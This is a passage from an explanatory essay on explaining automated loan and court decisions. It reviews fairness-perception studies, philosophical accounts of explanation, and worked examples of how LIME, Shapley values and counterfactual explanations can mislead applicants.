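*Ethicality* excludes practices such as deception and spying. To judge whether the bank met this rule, Dana would need to know where it got its data and whether the people concerned had agreed. If the bank bought her phone's location history and used it as a feature, an honest explanation might reveal this. If it used other people's location histories only while developing the model, an explanation of her refusal probably would not mention them. So here too, an explanation can expose a breach but cannot show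 that the bank complied.

Much of the information Dana would need is the same for every applicant, so the bank could publish its error rates, overrides, appeal results and data sources once, which would cost less than putting them in every letter. She would still have to trust the bank's figures about itself unless an outside auditor had checked them.

### How explanations affect judgments of fairness

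Schoeffer and colleagues tested the effect of adding information to a loan refusal. They trained a model on real home loan decisions and showed 397 online participants cases in which it had refused someone. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second group also learned that the decision was automated and saw the features, which the researchers call factors, with the applicant's details. A third also saw the factors ranked by importance, and a fourth received three counterfactual explanations as well. Participants then rated the system on a scale from 1 to 5. Schoeffer and colleagues report these averages:

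| Information shown | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Factors, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The list of factors alone made no statistically significant difference, but each later addition significantly raised informational fairness. Trustworthiness rose less. A statistical analysis suggested that information increased trust because it made people feel better informed. Once the researchers accounted for this effect, more information was associated with slightly lower trust, possibly because the disclosures also revealed features people disliked, such as gender.

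The ranking put gender last, which reassured many participants, though not necessarily with good reason. The ranking described the model's behaviour across many applicants, and a feature that matters little on average can still change the result for one person.

Binns and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. The first showed how strongly each feature had influenced the result, and the second showed which changes would have reversed it. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave success rates for people of the same age, sex or other category. In an experiment with 325 people, each participant in the explanation groups saw only one kind of explanation across 12 cases. The kind of explanation generally made no significant difference to their judgments, except about whether the process was fair in the loan cases and, in one comparison, whether the factors were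 appropriate.

The results changed when another 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for the same loan or insurance applicant. They judged the process less fair and the factors less appropriate when the explanation described a similar customer than when it showed which changes would have reversed the result. A rejected applicant usually sees just one letter, so the first experiment is closer to Dana's situation. It gives little support to the idea that one format will make applicants feel much more fairly treated than another.

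In both studies, participants judged what had happened to somebody else. They had no loan to lose and no way to appeal, so their reactions may differ from those of real applicants.

### What people want to know

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people in a British city while they worked through 15 cases each. Several had complaints that a better description of the model would not have fixed. One said there was "no sense of negotiation". Another objected that a success rate for similar people ignored an applicant's actual ability, and pointed out that a past borrower who had failed to repay might have become terminally ill. People were more accepting when an explanation offered a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less.

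Schoeffer and colleagues asked participants what information was missing. Among those told only of the refusal, 79 per cent felt they had too little information to judge whether the procedure was fair. Among those given all the explanations, only 22 per cent asked for more. The researchers counted people who skipped the question as satisfied, so these figures may understate how many wanted more information.

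People's questions also changed as they learned more about the decision. Those who knew nothing about it asked why the company had refused the loan. Once they had seen the list of factors, 23 per cent wanted to know why the system used those factors or left out others, such as earlier loans. Some people with the most information still asked about thresholds, or why the system was more likely to approve a loan for a house in a rural area. To answer that last question, the lender would have to give a justification, which another counterfactual would not provide.

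In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people choose what to ask about an AI system. The participants came from a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each had to decide whether to adopt either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for older people, and could question a researcher about it in two 15-minute rounds. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks were more interested in how it worked. If this holds more widely, a description of a system's calculations is least likely to satisfy the people who see the most risk in it.

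The answers made participants more confident, but some had trouble judging how well they understood the answers. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation has worked.

### Court rulings and the decision to appeal

Courts are a more demanding test, because people expect a hearing as well as reasons. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Giving litigants a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports that giving reasons raised perceived fairness among 4,250 participants in three scenarios about public decisions.

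Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin also asked whether people would appeal. They had 859 UK adults imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

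Whether fewer appeals would be good depends on who stops appealing. Take 1,000 people who lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and suppose that half of each group would appeal without an explanation. That makes 500 appeals, including 50 against wrong rulings. Now consider two explanations that would each reduce the total to 400:

- One merely reassures people, so 40 per cent of each group appeals. Only 40 of the wrong rulings now reach a higher court.
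- The other helps people tell whether the court made a mistake. Of those who lost rightly, 35 per cent appeal, and of those who lost wrongly, 85 per cent do. Now 85 of the wrong rulings reach a higher court.

A fall in the average intention to appeal is compatible with either pattern. To distinguish them, researchers would have to give some participants a sound ruling and others a faulty one, then compare how the explanation affects each group.

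There is also little evidence from real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's research review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. Someone facing eviction may read a court's reasons more suspiciously than someone asked to imagine losing a case in an online survey.

### Explanations that reassure without informing

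Schoeffer and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's sense of fairness reflects the quality of a procedure. If it does, people who receive more explanation of an untrustworthy system should feel better informed but trust it less. They could not test this in their own experiment because every participant saw decisions by the same model.

Research on *placebic explanations*, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information, suggests that people do not always distinguish them from real reasons. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people about to use a university copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the person said only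 that they had to make copies, which added no information to the request. When the person had twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, compared with 42 per cent who agreed when they heard the real reason.

Refused applicants have more at stake than people at a copying machine, so they may read more carefully. Careful reading can expose an empty reason, such as needing to make copies, but it cannot tell Dana whether a sentence about her "monthly budget" describes the model.

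More detail does not reliably solve the problem. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) finds that, in a deliberately extreme case, adding information to an explanation can persuade people to trust a discriminatory model more than they should. It warns that even accurate explanations can give a biased model undeserved authority.

Other evidence is more mixed. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations mostly left trust unchanged when a model was directly biased, meaning it used a protected characteristic such as gender. Explanations on their own did make people less likely to feel that such a model worked well. When the bias operated through a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected characteristic, explanations on their own made the model seem more predictable. Trust changed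 more often when the researchers also disclosed the bias and the correlation behind it. People who see gender listed in an explanation can object to it, but they may not recognise a proxy unless someone points it out.

A decision-maker that chose its explanations by how fairly treated people felt would have a reason to leave out information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that withholding some information from applicants in automated job interviews may avoid negative reactions. In an experiment by John-Mathews, selecting explanations by people's responses tended to favour those that made unethical decisions harder to notice. Ratings of perceived fairness can show that an explanation is confusing or insulting, but high ratings are weak evidence that the procedure was fair.

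### Is feeling respected enough?

A defender of these explanations can reply that respect matters in itself. In the Dublin study, the sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that letting people contest a decision helps correct errors and also respects their dignity, either as people who can reason for themselves or as members of a community. Respecting their dignity still matters when there is no error to correct. Even if the bank was right to refuse Dana and nothing she says will change the decision, it can still treat her as someone it owes an answer.

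A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley supports the claim that people want more than influence over a decision. Students thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a work target. But even those who could speak only after the decision was final rated it fairer than did those who had no say. This may be because people value being heard for its own sake, or because a show of listening was enough to win them over. The ratings alone cannot settle this, because both interpretations predict them.

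The reply works better for honest explanations than for empty ones. Most people who want respect want others to actually respect them, and they value feeling respected partly because they believe the feeling is accurate. Suppose Dana is pleased with a letter that seems to discuss her circumstances, then learns that the bank sent the same text to everyone it refused. She would probably feel worse than if she had received a plain form letter, because she felt respected on the basis of a false belief that the bank had encouraged.

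Respect is therefore a good reason to give candid explanations even to people who can do nothing with them. It can also justify courtesy when there is little to explain, since a curt refusal can be humiliating. But if the bank will not reconsider, respect requires it to tell Dana so, rather than invite comments that nobody will read.

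## When an account of a model counts as an explanation

A bank that wants to be candid with Dana still has to work out what would explain its refusal. It could truthfully write that the formula multiplies her income by 0.04, or that her estimated repayment probability was 0.67 when she needed 0.75, but either statement would do little to help her understand why she did not get the loan. Philosophers of science have long debated what makes a true statement about an event an explanation of it, and their answers now inform the debate about AI.

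### Refused rather than what?

Many philosophers think a why-question contains a hidden comparison. "Why did the bank refuse Dana?" could mean why it refused her rather than accepting her, why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, or why it refused her and not someone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Roughly, to explain why something happened in one case but not in another, we should name a cause that was present in the first case and has no counterpart in the second.

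Under the first bank's formula, what explains Dana's refusal depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose her friends Sam and Priya also asked for $15,000, and the bank accepted both, with an estimated repayment probability of 0.83 each. Sam earns $38,000, as Dana does, but uses only 40 per cent of the card limit. Priya uses 85 per cent, as Dana does, but earns $60,000. Because Dana and Sam earn the same, only card use explains why the bank refused Dana and accepted Sam. If Dana compares herself with Priya, only income explains the difference. Both explanations are true, but Dana could find either one unhelpful if she had the other friend in mind.

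In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) argues that we should consider contrasts between models and between sets of data, as well as between inputs. If another bank with a different model accepted Dana, she might ask why this one refused her. To answer, the bank would have to say something about how it built its model. Räz also argues that not all explanations are contrastive. Going through the whole formula might help Dana understand the refusal without comparing it with anything.

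Contrastive explanation fits well with Taylor's idea of naming what made a difference. The test is whether the event would have happened without a factor. A thrown rock explains a broken window if the window would have stayed whole without it. The test is less useful when either of two factors would have been enough, as with the model that refuses anyone with heavy card use or a low income. Changing only one of them would not have got Dana the loan, so neither passes the test on its own and the bank has to name both.

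The test is also too broad. The electric current in the bank's server made a difference to Dana's refusal, but only someone repairing the server would want to know about it. Taylor therefore adds that an explanation must suit the context. For example, if someone steals a car, an engineer may ask how the glass broke, while the thief's friend wants to know what the thief was thinking.

### What people expect from an explanation

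The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. As Mittelstadt and colleagues summarise the review, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

People tend to ask for an explanation when something seems abnormal, and they want to know why what they expected did not happen. If Dana has never missed a payment, she probably expected the bank to say yes. She does not want a complete list of causes. People usually pick one or two from a chain that may be endless, and they leave out what the listener already knows. It would be absurd to tell Dana that the bank would not have refused her if she had never applied, even though this is true.

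Explanations are social because people adapt them to what the listener believes, and the listener can ask for more or disagree. A letter is a poor substitute because Dana can't interrupt if the bank has guessed wrongly which comparison she has in mind. Researchers who designed explanations for AI paid little attention to such findings at first. Miller and colleagues reported in 2017 that none of the papers on one reading list in the field drew on social-science research about explanation.

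Miller's findings describe what people look for in an explanation, not what they are owed. An explanation can be contrastive, brief and well suited to its reader but still be false. Explainers must also select which causes to mention, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that they can choose the explanation least likely to make someone contest the decision.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

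Some post-hoc methods build a simple model that imitates a complex one, then use the imitation to explain what the complex one did. The imitation is never perfect, so critics doubt that it explains anything.

Suppose Dana applies to a second bank, whose model is too complex for anyone to read. The bank's analysts find that a simple rule gives the same output as the model for 95 applicants in 100: refuse people who use more than 80 per cent of their card limit, and accept everyone else. Dana uses 85 per cent, so the bank writes to her:

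> "We were unable to approve your application because you use more than 80 per cent of your card limit."

This explanation would be correct for most refused applicants. In Dana's case, the rule matches the model's output but gives the wrong reason. The model refused her because she moved house four months ago. Paying off her card would not have changed that, but the model would have accepted her with the card debt if she had lived at her address for a year.

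Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such imitations to simplified scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, but satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from relativity. Engineers can rely on Newton's laws because they know where the laws become inaccurate. Similarly, a simple rule about a bank's model can be useful to an expert who has tested its limits. It may mislead someone who doesn't know those limits, and Dana has no way to discover that she is one of the exceptions. Mittelstadt and colleagues want decision-makers to tell people where an approximation holds and why they chose it. They see more promise in counterfactual explanations, which a bank can compute exactly from the model itself.

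In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends the imitations against the rationalization objection. Under this objection, an imitation probably can't provide significant understanding because it computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts that imitations have both faults but denies the conclusion, because successful scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet students who learn it understand something about how gases behave. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model that assumes an infinite, asexually reproducing population. These false assumptions, or *idealisations*, remove complications and make it easier to see how bats benefit from sharing over repeated encounters.

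In Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causes. An analyst at the second bank could use the 80 per cent rule to predict most refusals and to see that the model relies heavily on card use. This understanding can expose serious faults. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until a post-hoc method showed that it relied on snow in the background.

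However, this defence does not extend to Dana's letter. Fleisher also holds that people are owed the true moral reasons for decisions such as loan refusals. If a bank blames an applicant's low income when something else drove the decision, it has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. So the rule can help the analyst understand the model, even though the bank wrongs Dana by citing that rule as the reason for her refusal. Mittelstadt treats an approximation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements rather than as an explanation itself. Such a tool can work for most applicants and still produce a false statement about one of them.

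### When an idealisation deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell acceptable idealisations from deceptive ones, and contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing effort, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms and too little on highways, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, so a falsehood alone doesn't make an idealisation unacceptable.

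Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result it explains. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between molecules hardly affect how a gas behaves, so physicists can leave them out of the ideal gas law. An idealisation must also suit its purpose, and its audience must be able to recognise it as an idealisation. Most people who use the gas law know enough physics to see where it simplifies, but people who receive explanations of AI decisions often know little about how the models work.

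One of several tests Sullivan considers is whether the imitation and the model give the same output for every applicant. The 80 per cent rule fails this test because it is wrong about five applicants in 100. But the rule and the model both refuse Dana, so comparing their outputs would not reveal what is wrong with her letter.

Another test applies to a single decision. Like one of the faithfulness tests described earlier, it removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's output stays the same. The bank's letter implies that Dana's recent move was irrelevant. But the model accepts her if the bank replaces her four months at the address with a typical figure of several years, so the explanation fails. The drawback is that the bank would have to run this test for every applicant.

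A looser standard requires only that an explanation pass with a high enough probability. Sullivan thinks this could suit someone looking for errors or bias in a model. It is less suitable for people affected by a decision, who may want to know the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues, Fleisher, and Sullivan therefore disagree about how much an imitation can explain, but none of their views supports sending Dana this letter. The bank could truthfully tell her that its model usually refuses people with her card use and that the bank has not checked whether this was why she was refused, but that would not answer her question.

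The bank may not have intended to mislead her. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that deceptive explanations can also result from technical limitations, cognitive biases and an organisation's priorities. The analysts might know that the rule has exceptions, while the employee who wrote the letter does not.

### Causes, evidence and justification

Suppose the second bank checks Dana's case and corrects its letter:

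> "We would have approved your application if you had lived at your current address for at least a year."

This is exactly true of the model. Dana now knows what caused the output, but not why a recent move is evidence that someone will fail to repay. Perhaps 12 per cent of recent movers in the bank's records defaulted, compared with 6 per cent of other borrowers. That would make a recent move a warning sign, but how much it should count depends on why recent movers defaulted more often. If many of them had moved because they could no longer afford their rent, the pattern is weak evidence about someone who moved to be closer to work. To find out, the bank would have to study its past borrowers, because more detail about the model would not show why they defaulted.

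Huang and Grote distinguish *epistemic justification*, which concerns whether a model's outputs are reliable, from *moral justification*, which concerns things like fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. An unreliable model will almost inevitably fail morally too, but a reliable model may still be morally indefensible, for example because it predicts the wrong thing. Health costs are easy to measure, but a model that predicts them well may be a bad guide to who needs care.

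Now suppose Dana moved to get away from a violent partner. Suppose also that the bank's evidence is good, and that people who have recently left violent partners do default more often, because leaving is expensive. The letter is faithful and the feature helps predict repayment, but the refusal is still hard to defend. It makes leaving harder for people in danger, and the bank could have asked her why she moved. A lender might answer that it should be free to use any accurate predictor, because other borrowers end up paying for defaults. A better description of the model would not resolve this disagreement about what banks may hold against people.

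Taylor makes the same point about YouTube as about loan history. Suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles videos the person has watched. The company might use similarity because people tend to watch similar videos, or because it has found that people who watch conspiracy theories are especially likely to binge-watch. The second practice is more exploitative, but the explanation "we recommended this because it is similar" is true of both.

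The causal account is still needed because it identifies what the bank has to justify. While Dana believed the first letter, she might have spent weeks arguing about card debt. Even an excellent defence of counting card debt against applicants would have been irrelevant, since her debt did not affect the decision.

### Is interpretability the wrong goal?

Researchers may be putting their effort in the wrong place if people can understand a model and still not know whether its use is justified. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes the widespread view that black boxes pose an important problem. Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who call for interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself.

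Fleisher answers the complaint about the meaning of "interpretable" by defining a model as interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough. The word still has a meaning under this definition, even though the same model may be interpretable to an engineer and not to Dana.

Krishnan's other point is harder to answer. A regulator can check the second bank's model for unreliable predictions or sex discrimination without understanding how it works, much as Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes. These checks would give better evidence of either fault than an explanation of Dana's refusal would.

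But tests mostly find the problems that somebody thought to look for. A regulator would have little reason to compare recent movers with other applicants before learning that the model used time at an address. The classifier that relied on snow would also have passed any test in which the wolves were standing in snow. Explanations can therefore show people what to test, even when the test provides the proof. This is a more modest role than many advocates of interpretability have in mind, and it matters more to auditors than to Dana.

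### The "bait and switch"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, agree that it is desirable for people to understand the reasons behind automated decisions. They argue, however, that post-hoc methods are presented as providing this understanding but actually provide something else. A Canadian bill from 2022, for example, would have required organisations to disclose "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". If a bank complied by using an imitation of its model, it would disclose the factors that matter in the imitation.

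Babic and Cohen distinguish three functions. In a loan case, *g* would be the true but unknown relationship between people's features and repayment. The bank's model, *f*, is an estimate of *g*. The explanation method builds a simpler function, *h*, to imitate *f*. Because *h* is built to match the model, even a close match is no evidence that the model is right about who repays.

Babic and Cohen fault the resulting explanations for being non-unique, insincere and made after the fact. The explanations are not unique because whoever builds *h* must decide how simple to make it and how to measure its closeness to *f*. Mathematics does not dictate these choices, and different choices could give Dana different reasons. Babic and Cohen call the methods "insincere-by-design" because they produce a rationale separately from the process that produced the decision. They conclude that such explanations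 often can't help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or show whether anyone deserves blame.

An explanation produced after a decision can still be sound, just as accident investigators often find the true cause of an accident. The charge of insincerity is convincing against the letter about card use, but less so against the corrected letter, because the bank checked that Dana's recent move had made a difference in the model itself. Lack of uniqueness remains a problem for the corrected letter, because the bank still chose which change to mention.

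Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are suitable, and want lawmakers to openly acknowledge any loss of accuracy. With such a model, Dana could see what caused the bank to refuse her instead of relying on an imitation of the model. She still might not learn why the bank considered the rule fair, since even an indefensible rule can be stated clearly.

A different response is to build systems that offer reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue that a person often has to be directly responsible for a decision made with the help of AI. They argue that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation to be responsible, and they think an explanation in terms of reasons is especially suitable. They explore how an AI system might provide one, focusing on cases in which the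 person and the system disagree.

At the second bank, a loan officer might want to accept Dana when the system recommends refusing her. If the recommendation listed her recent move as the reason, the officer could ask her about it and decide that it should not count. The officer could then defend the decision to Dana or a regulator with reasons the officer actually accepts, which answers part of Babic and Cohen's complaint about sincerity.

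This works only if the officer really weighs the reason. If the officer always follows the recommendation, then by Taylor's test the stated reason made no difference to the refusal, because the officer would have refused Dana whatever reason the system gave. The system might also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its calculation, and an officer who weighed that reason would be judging the wrong thing.

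## How attribution and counterfactual methods work and where they fail

A bank whose model nobody can read needs a way to find the reasons it gives applicants in its letters. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual search are among the most popular methods, and all three can be used without looking inside the model. The bank's software changes an applicant's features, records how the output changes and summarises the results.

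We can check all of them by hand on a made-up score. A third bank gives applicants 60 points if they have both a steady income and low debt; either one alone earns nothing. It gives 10 points for a long-held address, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. Omar has lived in the same flat for years, but his income is irregular and his debt is high. He scores 10, and the bank refuses him.

### LIME

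Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model and each z is an altered copy of the applicant. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the applicant more closely, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The software works in five steps:

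1. Make many copies of the applicant, changing some features at random.
2. Run the bank's model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the applicant, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few features.
5. Report the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

Omar has three yes-or-no features, so there are only eight possible versions of him. Suppose each change to a copy divides its weight by four. The best-fitting sum is then

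score ≈ 7.6 + 12 (if income becomes steady) + 12 (if debt becomes low) − 10 (if he loses the address)

The copies with both a steady income and low debt get little weight because they differ from Omar in two ways. They are also the only copies that score 60 or more, so the fitted sum largely fails to reflect those scores. If all eight versions counted equally, the two 12s would become 30s. In a very narrow neighbourhood they would shrink towards zero, which is accurate for anyone who changes only one thing. Omar's application doesn't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be.

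Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. They also used LIME to examine a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which its developers would have struggled to notice from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

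### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to AI models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and they share the difference between the applicant's output and a reference output. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

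The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output for a hypothetical person with the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. We are turning the reference person into the applicant one feature at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging each feature's change over all the orders.

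A reference person with a steady income, low debt and no long-held address scores 60. The three features can be switched to Omar's values in six orders. In three of them, income is switched before debt, which breaks the combination of steady income and low debt and lowers the score by 60 points. In the other three, the debt switch has already broken the combination, so switching income has no effect. Income therefore gets an average of −30. Debt gets −30 for the same reason, and the address gets +10. The three numbers add up to −50, the difference between the reference person's 60 and Omar's 10.

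Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add them up, only Shapley values have these three properties. The numbers add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME's usual settings can violate the first property, as they do for Omar, whose fitted sum is 7.6 points instead of 10.

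However, the proof does not determine which reference person the bank should use. Suppose the reference person also lacks a steady income and so scores zero. Income gets 0, because it is the same for both people. Debt also gets 0, because low debt earns nothing without a steady income. Only the address gets a nonzero number, +10, so the explanation of Omar's refusal would contain only a factor in his favour. In practice, the software usually averages over many reference people. If half resembled the first and half the second, it would report −15 for income, −15 for debt and +10 for the address.

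These complications don't arise when a model's score is a weighted sum of its features. The order doesn't matter, and a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. The percentages in Dana's first letter came from this calculation. Her card use, for example, accounted for −2 × (0.85 − 0.40) = −0.90 of a total difference of −1.50, or 60 per cent.

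### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that help people act, even if they don't understand the model. Their ideal counterfactual is the smallest change to the features that gives the desired result. For Omar's bank, the search is for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

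where x stands for Omar's actual features and d is a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ from the median on feature k. A change of $5,000 therefore counts as small if incomes vary widely. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. The software starts with random feature values and adjusts them to bring the output close to the target while keeping them close to the applicant's own values. It repeats this from other starting points and keeps the best result, although the bank could report several.

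Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters. Their example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under a distance that ignored the different scales of the features, the student would have needed a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and to be white to avoid that prediction. Under the distance they recommend, the student would have needed the same grade average, an exam score of 33.5 and, again, to be white. The first distance produced impossible advice, but both showed that the network used race.

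For Omar, the nearest change that works is a steady income together with low debt. The software could miss this combination if it tried one change at a time and kept only those that raised his score, because it would find none and stop.

### What the applicant would conclude

Omar does not want these numbers for their own sake. He wants to know what would happen if his circumstances changed, and he would probably read them with that in mind:

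| Explanation | What Omar might conclude | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: +12 for steady income, +12 for low debt | "Even if I manage both, I will have about 32 points and they will refuse me." | He would have 70 points and get the loan. |
| Shapley values: −30, −30, +10 | "A steady income alone would take me to 40 points." | He would still have 10. |
| Shapley values with the other reference person: 0, 0, +10 | "My income and debt did not count against me." | Together they are why the bank refused him. |
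| Counterfactual: steady income and low debt | "I need both, and I had better not move." | He needs both, but could move. |

The counterfactual serves him best, but he could easily make one mistake with it. Because it keeps his address fixed, he might turn down a steady job in another city to protect his 10 points, even though 60 would be enough without them.

Omar's mistake about the first set of Shapley values is harder to prevent, because those numbers would be right at another bank. Suppose a second bank gives 30 points for a steady income, 30 for low debt and 10 for a long-held address, and also lends at 50. It makes the same decision as Omar's bank about every applicant, and his score and Shapley values are the same at both. But at the second bank a steady income really would take him to 40, and he cannot tell from the attribution which bank he is dealing with.

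Advice can also change abruptly between very similar applicants. Suppose a lender approves loans up to $5,000 under one scheme and loans over $20,000 under another, but nothing in between. The lender should tell someone who asks for $12,000 to ask for less and someone who asks for $13,000 to ask for more. If the advice changed gradually, the lender would tell somebody in the middle to change nothing, and then refuse that person again. Fokkema (2023) proves that, in general, no single attribution method can both point to changes that work and give similar people similar explanations, and the result also covers counterfactuals. One way around this is to give people several explanations, such as one for each loan scheme.

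### How often the methods are right

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) cites 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues showing that LIME, SHAP and other methods often give substantially different attributions for the same model, and that practitioners have no reliable way to resolve the disagreement. Two methods that agree may also both be wrong, because they can share a fault. Researchers therefore need to test the methods on cases where they already know the correct attribution.

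*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested LIME and SHAP on neural networks trained on data generated from known formulas. Each artificial person had 20 features, most of them irrelevant. The paper compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. When the formula added up the features, LIME scored 0.70 and SHAP 0.64. When it multiplied some features together, so that the effect of one depended on another, LIME fell to 0.23 and SHAP to 0.47. In that case, LIME gave 63 per cent of the total importance to irrelevant features, and SHAP gave them 50 per cent.

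Some of these errors may come from the networks. Katakam derived the true rankings from the formula, but a network can learn to use an irrelevant feature, and a faithful explanation should then include it. Katakam reduced but did not eliminate this problem by counting only cases that the network classified correctly. The decline is still what we would expect from Omar's score, where the value of a steady income depends on debt.

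The methods differed much less on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. Katakam took the features that each method ranked highest, replaced their values with averages, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. The results for the five methods were within about 2 per cent of each other. But this test uses a ranking averaged over many people, so a method could do well on it and still be wrong about an individual applicant.

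### Different models, different reasons

Even a perfect attribution method could give different explanations for two scores that produce the same decisions. Omar's bank could replace its score with one that gives 40 points for a steady income, 20 for low debt and 5 for the address. Every decision would stay the same, because people would still need both a steady income and low debt to reach 50. But Omar's Shapley values would change from −30, −30 and +10 to −40, −20 and +5, so income would look twice as important as debt.

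Thackshanaramana measured how often this happens, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. The type of model made the biggest difference. Models built from decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with linear models, which add up weighted features. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions contribute most to the tree-based model's rating, at 38 per cent of the total, while age contributes most to the linear model's, at 42 per cent.

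Thackshanaramana argues that the disagreement persists even with more data whenever the true pattern contains interactions between features, because a tree-based model can represent interactions that a linear model cannot.

Both explanations of the defendant's rating may be faithful, each to its own model. But whether age was the main reason depends partly on which type of model the developer chose, so it isn't simply a fact about the defendant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary. The decision-maker often chooses both the model and the explanation method. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot provide the transparency the law is meant to ensure when the interests of the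 decision-maker and the person affected conflict.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons, to show how easily chance can produce a finding.

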